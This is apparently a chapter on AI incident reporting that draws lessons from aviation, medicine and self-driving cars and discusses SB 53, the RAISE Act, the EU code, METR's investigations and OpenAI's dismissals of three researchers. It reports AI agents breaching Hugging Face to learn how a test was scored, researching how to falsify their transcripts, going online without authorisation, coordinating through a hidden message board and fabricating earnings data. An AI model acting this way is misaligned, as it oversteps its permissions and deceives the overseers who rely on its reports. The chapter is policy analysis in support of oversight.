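The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents, and it also investigated Uber's crash in Tempe. It has the legal power to demand evidence. Manufacturers and airlines may contribute technical staff to an investigation, but lawyers and insurers may not take part, and the board writes the analysis itself. The board cannot order changes, but it publishes its recommendations, and the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it. Courts may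 not use the board's conclusions in claims for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to cooperate.

Immunity encourages people to report, and publication lets other organisations use what they reported. Suppose that five AI labs each have a 30% chance of noticing a certain kind of near miss in a given year. A lab that learns only from its own experience has a 30% chance of being warned. If all five publish what they find, and their chances are independent, the figure rises to

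1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The real gain would be smaller, because labs use similar methods and sometimes the same suppliers, so they tend to miss the same things.

### Whether reporting prevents accidents

US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Near-miss reporting probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because cockpit warning systems, engines and training also improved, and no experiment has compared airlines with and without a reporting system. ASRS figures can't show how much it helped either, because the reports are voluntary and an increase may mean more danger or just more willingness to report.

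The crash that ended that run, in January 2025, shows the risk of relying on reports alone. An army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The safety board then examined records from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had access to data showing the pattern but had not moved the helicopter route.

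In hospitals, by contrast, much of the information is never reported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not thought the event was something they were supposed to report. OpenAI's on-call staff may have thought much the same about the agents' message board in June 2026.

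Reporting systems are good at finding hazards when people trust them, and they have helped fix individual hazards. The evidence that they lower accident rates is much weaker. Lowering those rates depends on someone having both the duty and the power to act on patterns in the reports.

### What AI developers have to report

AI has no equivalent of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The AI Incident Database, a public collection, draws its entries from published accounts. Its entry on Anthropic's security tests, for example, lists 16 reports. The database is useful for research, but it provides no warning of events that companies have kept private.

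Lawmakers have started to require reports from the largest developers. The main laws differ in several ways:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
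| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | State emergency services office | State financial services department | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

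The EU's deadlines come from the code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These reports are not public. OpenAI has signed the code and uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its compliance document for both California and the EU.

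The narrow definition of an incident matters more than the short deadlines. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the California and New York laws and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. One of those three, for example, requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which officials would probably learn about without a report.

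The fourth kind is the only one that could cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. It requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets some of these conditions but may well fail the last, since it caused limited financial damage and injured nobody. They wrote in July, before OpenAI and METR published their reports. The later finding that agents researched how to falsify their own transcripts makes deception easier to argue, although the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer.

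Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the law requires a company to report only after it has established deception or increased risk, which usually takes an investigation. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or expose a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. The duty would also cover models that a company uses only internally. To keep such a broad duty manageable, the first report could be a short notice, with details later, and companies might submit some reports in anonymous or combined form. Regulators would need power to adjust the definition of a reportable event as they learned which events mattered.

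A company that must report every oddity may send regulators thousands of trivial notices, or let its lawyers write them. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if companies must report only what a risk assessment finds, they have a reason to assess less carefully. Even so, the wider definition is better. OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the breach one day after finding that its agents had caused it, which is faster than any of these laws would have required. But outsiders had not been told about the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, and a law that applies only after serious harm would not have required OpenAI to report it.

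Self-driving cars show that an AI reporting rule can be enforced. Since 2021 the US highway safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, the General Motors affiliate, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million, and it paid another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. This rule is easier to enforce partly because a crash is much easier to define than a loss of control.

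### Protection for whistleblowers

A *whistleblower* is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger, often inside their own organisation. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

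California's SB 53 protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an infrastructure engineer who found a message board full of AI agents might not qualify. To be protected, an employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

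New York's act has no comparable protection. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to violations of the AI Act. The directive can protect people who go to the press, typically after they have reported internally or to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action.

### Enforcement so far

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and then served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. With a subpoena, the state can obtain records that METR's invited investigators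 could not, including emails about who saw which alert.

In November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The case was less than a month old in early December, so it is too soon to say whether it will reveal the internal record.

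Congress had passed no general reporting law for frontier AI by then. Duball reported that companies were beginning in October to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump had laid out. A law could go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about a near miss without waiting for the company to decide it was reportable.

### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

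So far, embarrassment has led to disclosures faster than legislation has. On 4 September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

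The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the episode did not fit cleanly into the EU code's categories, since filling an abandoned wiki is neither an ordinary security breach nor obviously a serious harm. The episode was still worth knowing about as a sign of what agents might do elsewhere.

OpenAI published its reporting rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can now flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, have no fixed deadline. Legal and security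 obligations can delay any report. An employee who wants to disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leaders.

This covers many events that the state laws leave out. In one of the six incidents, agents that were supposed to train separately used an internal software store as a message board. In another, a model looked for exposed login keys on a public site and made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Neither incident would clearly have been reportable in California.

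The deadlines are less strict than they look. They appear to depend on how reviewers classify a case, and OpenAI has set no limit on how long a case can go unflagged. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about eleven months before publication. Disclosure may also embarrass the senior leaders to whom employees appeal. The framework would be stronger if an outside body could see the cases OpenAI decides not to publish.

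Anthropic has also promised regular reports on its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will publish and when, but publication works only if readers notice the important parts. Its August 2026 risk report described a possible near miss, in which filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not run on some of the company's contractor traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the document, yet most coverage led with a change in Anthropic's risk rating.

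Incident reporting can still work well. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the search that uncovered Anthropic's own break-ins began only after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. In 1974, by contrast, United did not share its warning outside the company.

### Investigators who come by invitation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has become the closest thing AI has to an accident investigator. Unlike the safety board, it can investigate inside a company only if the company agrees.

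After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them question staff. Greenblatt and his colleagues called this an excellent precedent, and their work corrected the public account. They found, for instance, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, whereas most people had assumed the agents wanted the answers.

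However, Forlini reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI's report came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen it beforehand or checked its claims.

The outside investigators' task was to explain what the agents did. It did not cover why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or what happened to the warning in May, questions that would be central in an aviation inquiry. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of how its employees behaved, although they have an independent account of the software's behaviour.

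OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators sensibly stated at the top that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust METR and Redwood on that point, but the claim is specific. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, which is harder for a reader to assess.

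METR had already described a much more thorough inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also wants them to judge whether the company's planned repairs would address the causes. METR expects this to take weeks or months, while the safety board took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash.

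Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It initially runs for eight weeks but can be extended, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to the fourth incident.

The investigation's result is not yet public. On 5 December, about twelve weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR's front page listed its OpenAI inquiry and an October assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but no report on the Anthropic incidents. The investigation may simply have been extended. For now, Anthropic's own account of the incidents is the only detailed one.

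METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests what outside reviewers can do under good terms. For a review of the company's report on sabotage risks, Anthropic gave METR (2025) the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it and interviews with key employees. In a review the following March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions and said whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. METR (2026) also revised its review of another Anthropic risk report and published both versions with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see whether an objection disappeared after the company replied.

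METR has also examined several companies at once, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report is the closest the AI industry has come to pooling records of near misses across competitors. It was published in May, the same month an OpenAI team first saw agents getting online without permission, but its publication did not prevent the summer's breach.

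METR takes no fee for this kind of assessment, but it depends on the companies for access to models and for computing credits. A company that disliked a report could refuse the next assessment. Nothing suggests that METR has softened its conclusions for this reason, but an investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about losing access.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers responded with a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

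Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the company needed "a high degree of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what information was involved.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

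Outsiders cannot tell who is right because the documents that would settle it are private. A lab has legitimate secrets, including unrepaired security weaknesses, and a well-meaning employee can carelessly pass one on. A lab can also enforce a real rule selectively against people who have become inconvenient. By refusing to be specific, OpenAI avoids revealing more but also prevents anyone from checking its explanation.

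The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, regardless of who is right. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), retaliation is misconduct, and employees should report something even if they are unsure whether it is serious. An employee who has read that policy may still reasonably decide to say less after hearing that a colleague lost his job over his contact with an investigator.

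A written rule agreed in advance could have prevented much of this dispute. Pilots who report to NASA know beforehand what the FAA may do with the report. Anthropic's agreement gives employees permission to share confidential information with METR. If OpenAI had specified what staff could tell the investigators and through which channel, either Korbak would have followed the rule or OpenAI could point to the breach. State law offers little help because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include an outside evaluator like METR.

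### When employees speak up

Fear of dismissal is only one reason people keep quiet. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, 85% of whom recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many worried about being seen as a troublemaker or damaging a relationship. Others thought speaking up would make no difference. A whistleblower law can reduce the fear of losing a job, but it doesn't help people who keep quiet because they expect to be ignored.

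People can be less likely to report a problem when they think others have noticed it too. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the victim's voice was cut off, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. The same reasoning applies easily to an organisation in which several teams can see the same alert, although an emergency among strangers is quite different from a risk at work.

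Managers can considerably affect whether staff report mistakes. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-led ones to have fewer. They had higher recorded rates, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but later work on what she called *psychological safety* has mostly supported the idea. A lab that reports many incidents may therefore be safer than one that reports none. If regulators and journalists treat a high count as a disgrace, companies will record fewer incidents.

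### Missing warnings and missing listeners

Government lawyers, tribunal members and a barrister all questioned Robodebt's use of income averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of Human Services in early 2017 about wrong debts, but the scheme continued. Another reporting channel would only have added to the unheeded warnings. Officials needed to be required to answer the warnings, and the warnings needed a way to reach ministers and the public. Publishing the tribunal's decisions would have helped a great deal.

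Michigan's agency also needed someone to heed warnings more than it needed new ones, since it often lost appeals over fraud. The people wrongly accused had been complaining by phone to staff who could not reopen a case. A confidential reporting system for employees might have collected those complaints in one place, but someone with power over the fraud rules would have had to read them.

Uber received at least one direct warning. Five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed executives that the test cars were in accidents too often and that the operators were poorly supervised, The Information reported in December 2018. He did not describe the combination of faults that killed Elaine Herzberg, but a company with an independent safety manager might have slowed the tests while someone looked into his complaint. His experience fits the finding that employees think speaking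 up is worthwhile only if they expect a response.

OpenAI's two cases need both kinds of remedy. Its staff saw agents going online in May and found the message board in June, but no one with the authority to stop the tests was listening to them. Before the GPT-4o release, testers felt that something was wrong, but their warning was still vague. A channel that accepted vague concerns, as ASRS does, might have led someone to ask them for examples.

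No one had a clear early warning to report about either the sepsis model or Anthropic's tests. Nurses could see the sepsis model's false alarms but rarely the patients it missed. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular is known to have noticed the open internet connection. In both cases, the information was in records that no one had examined.
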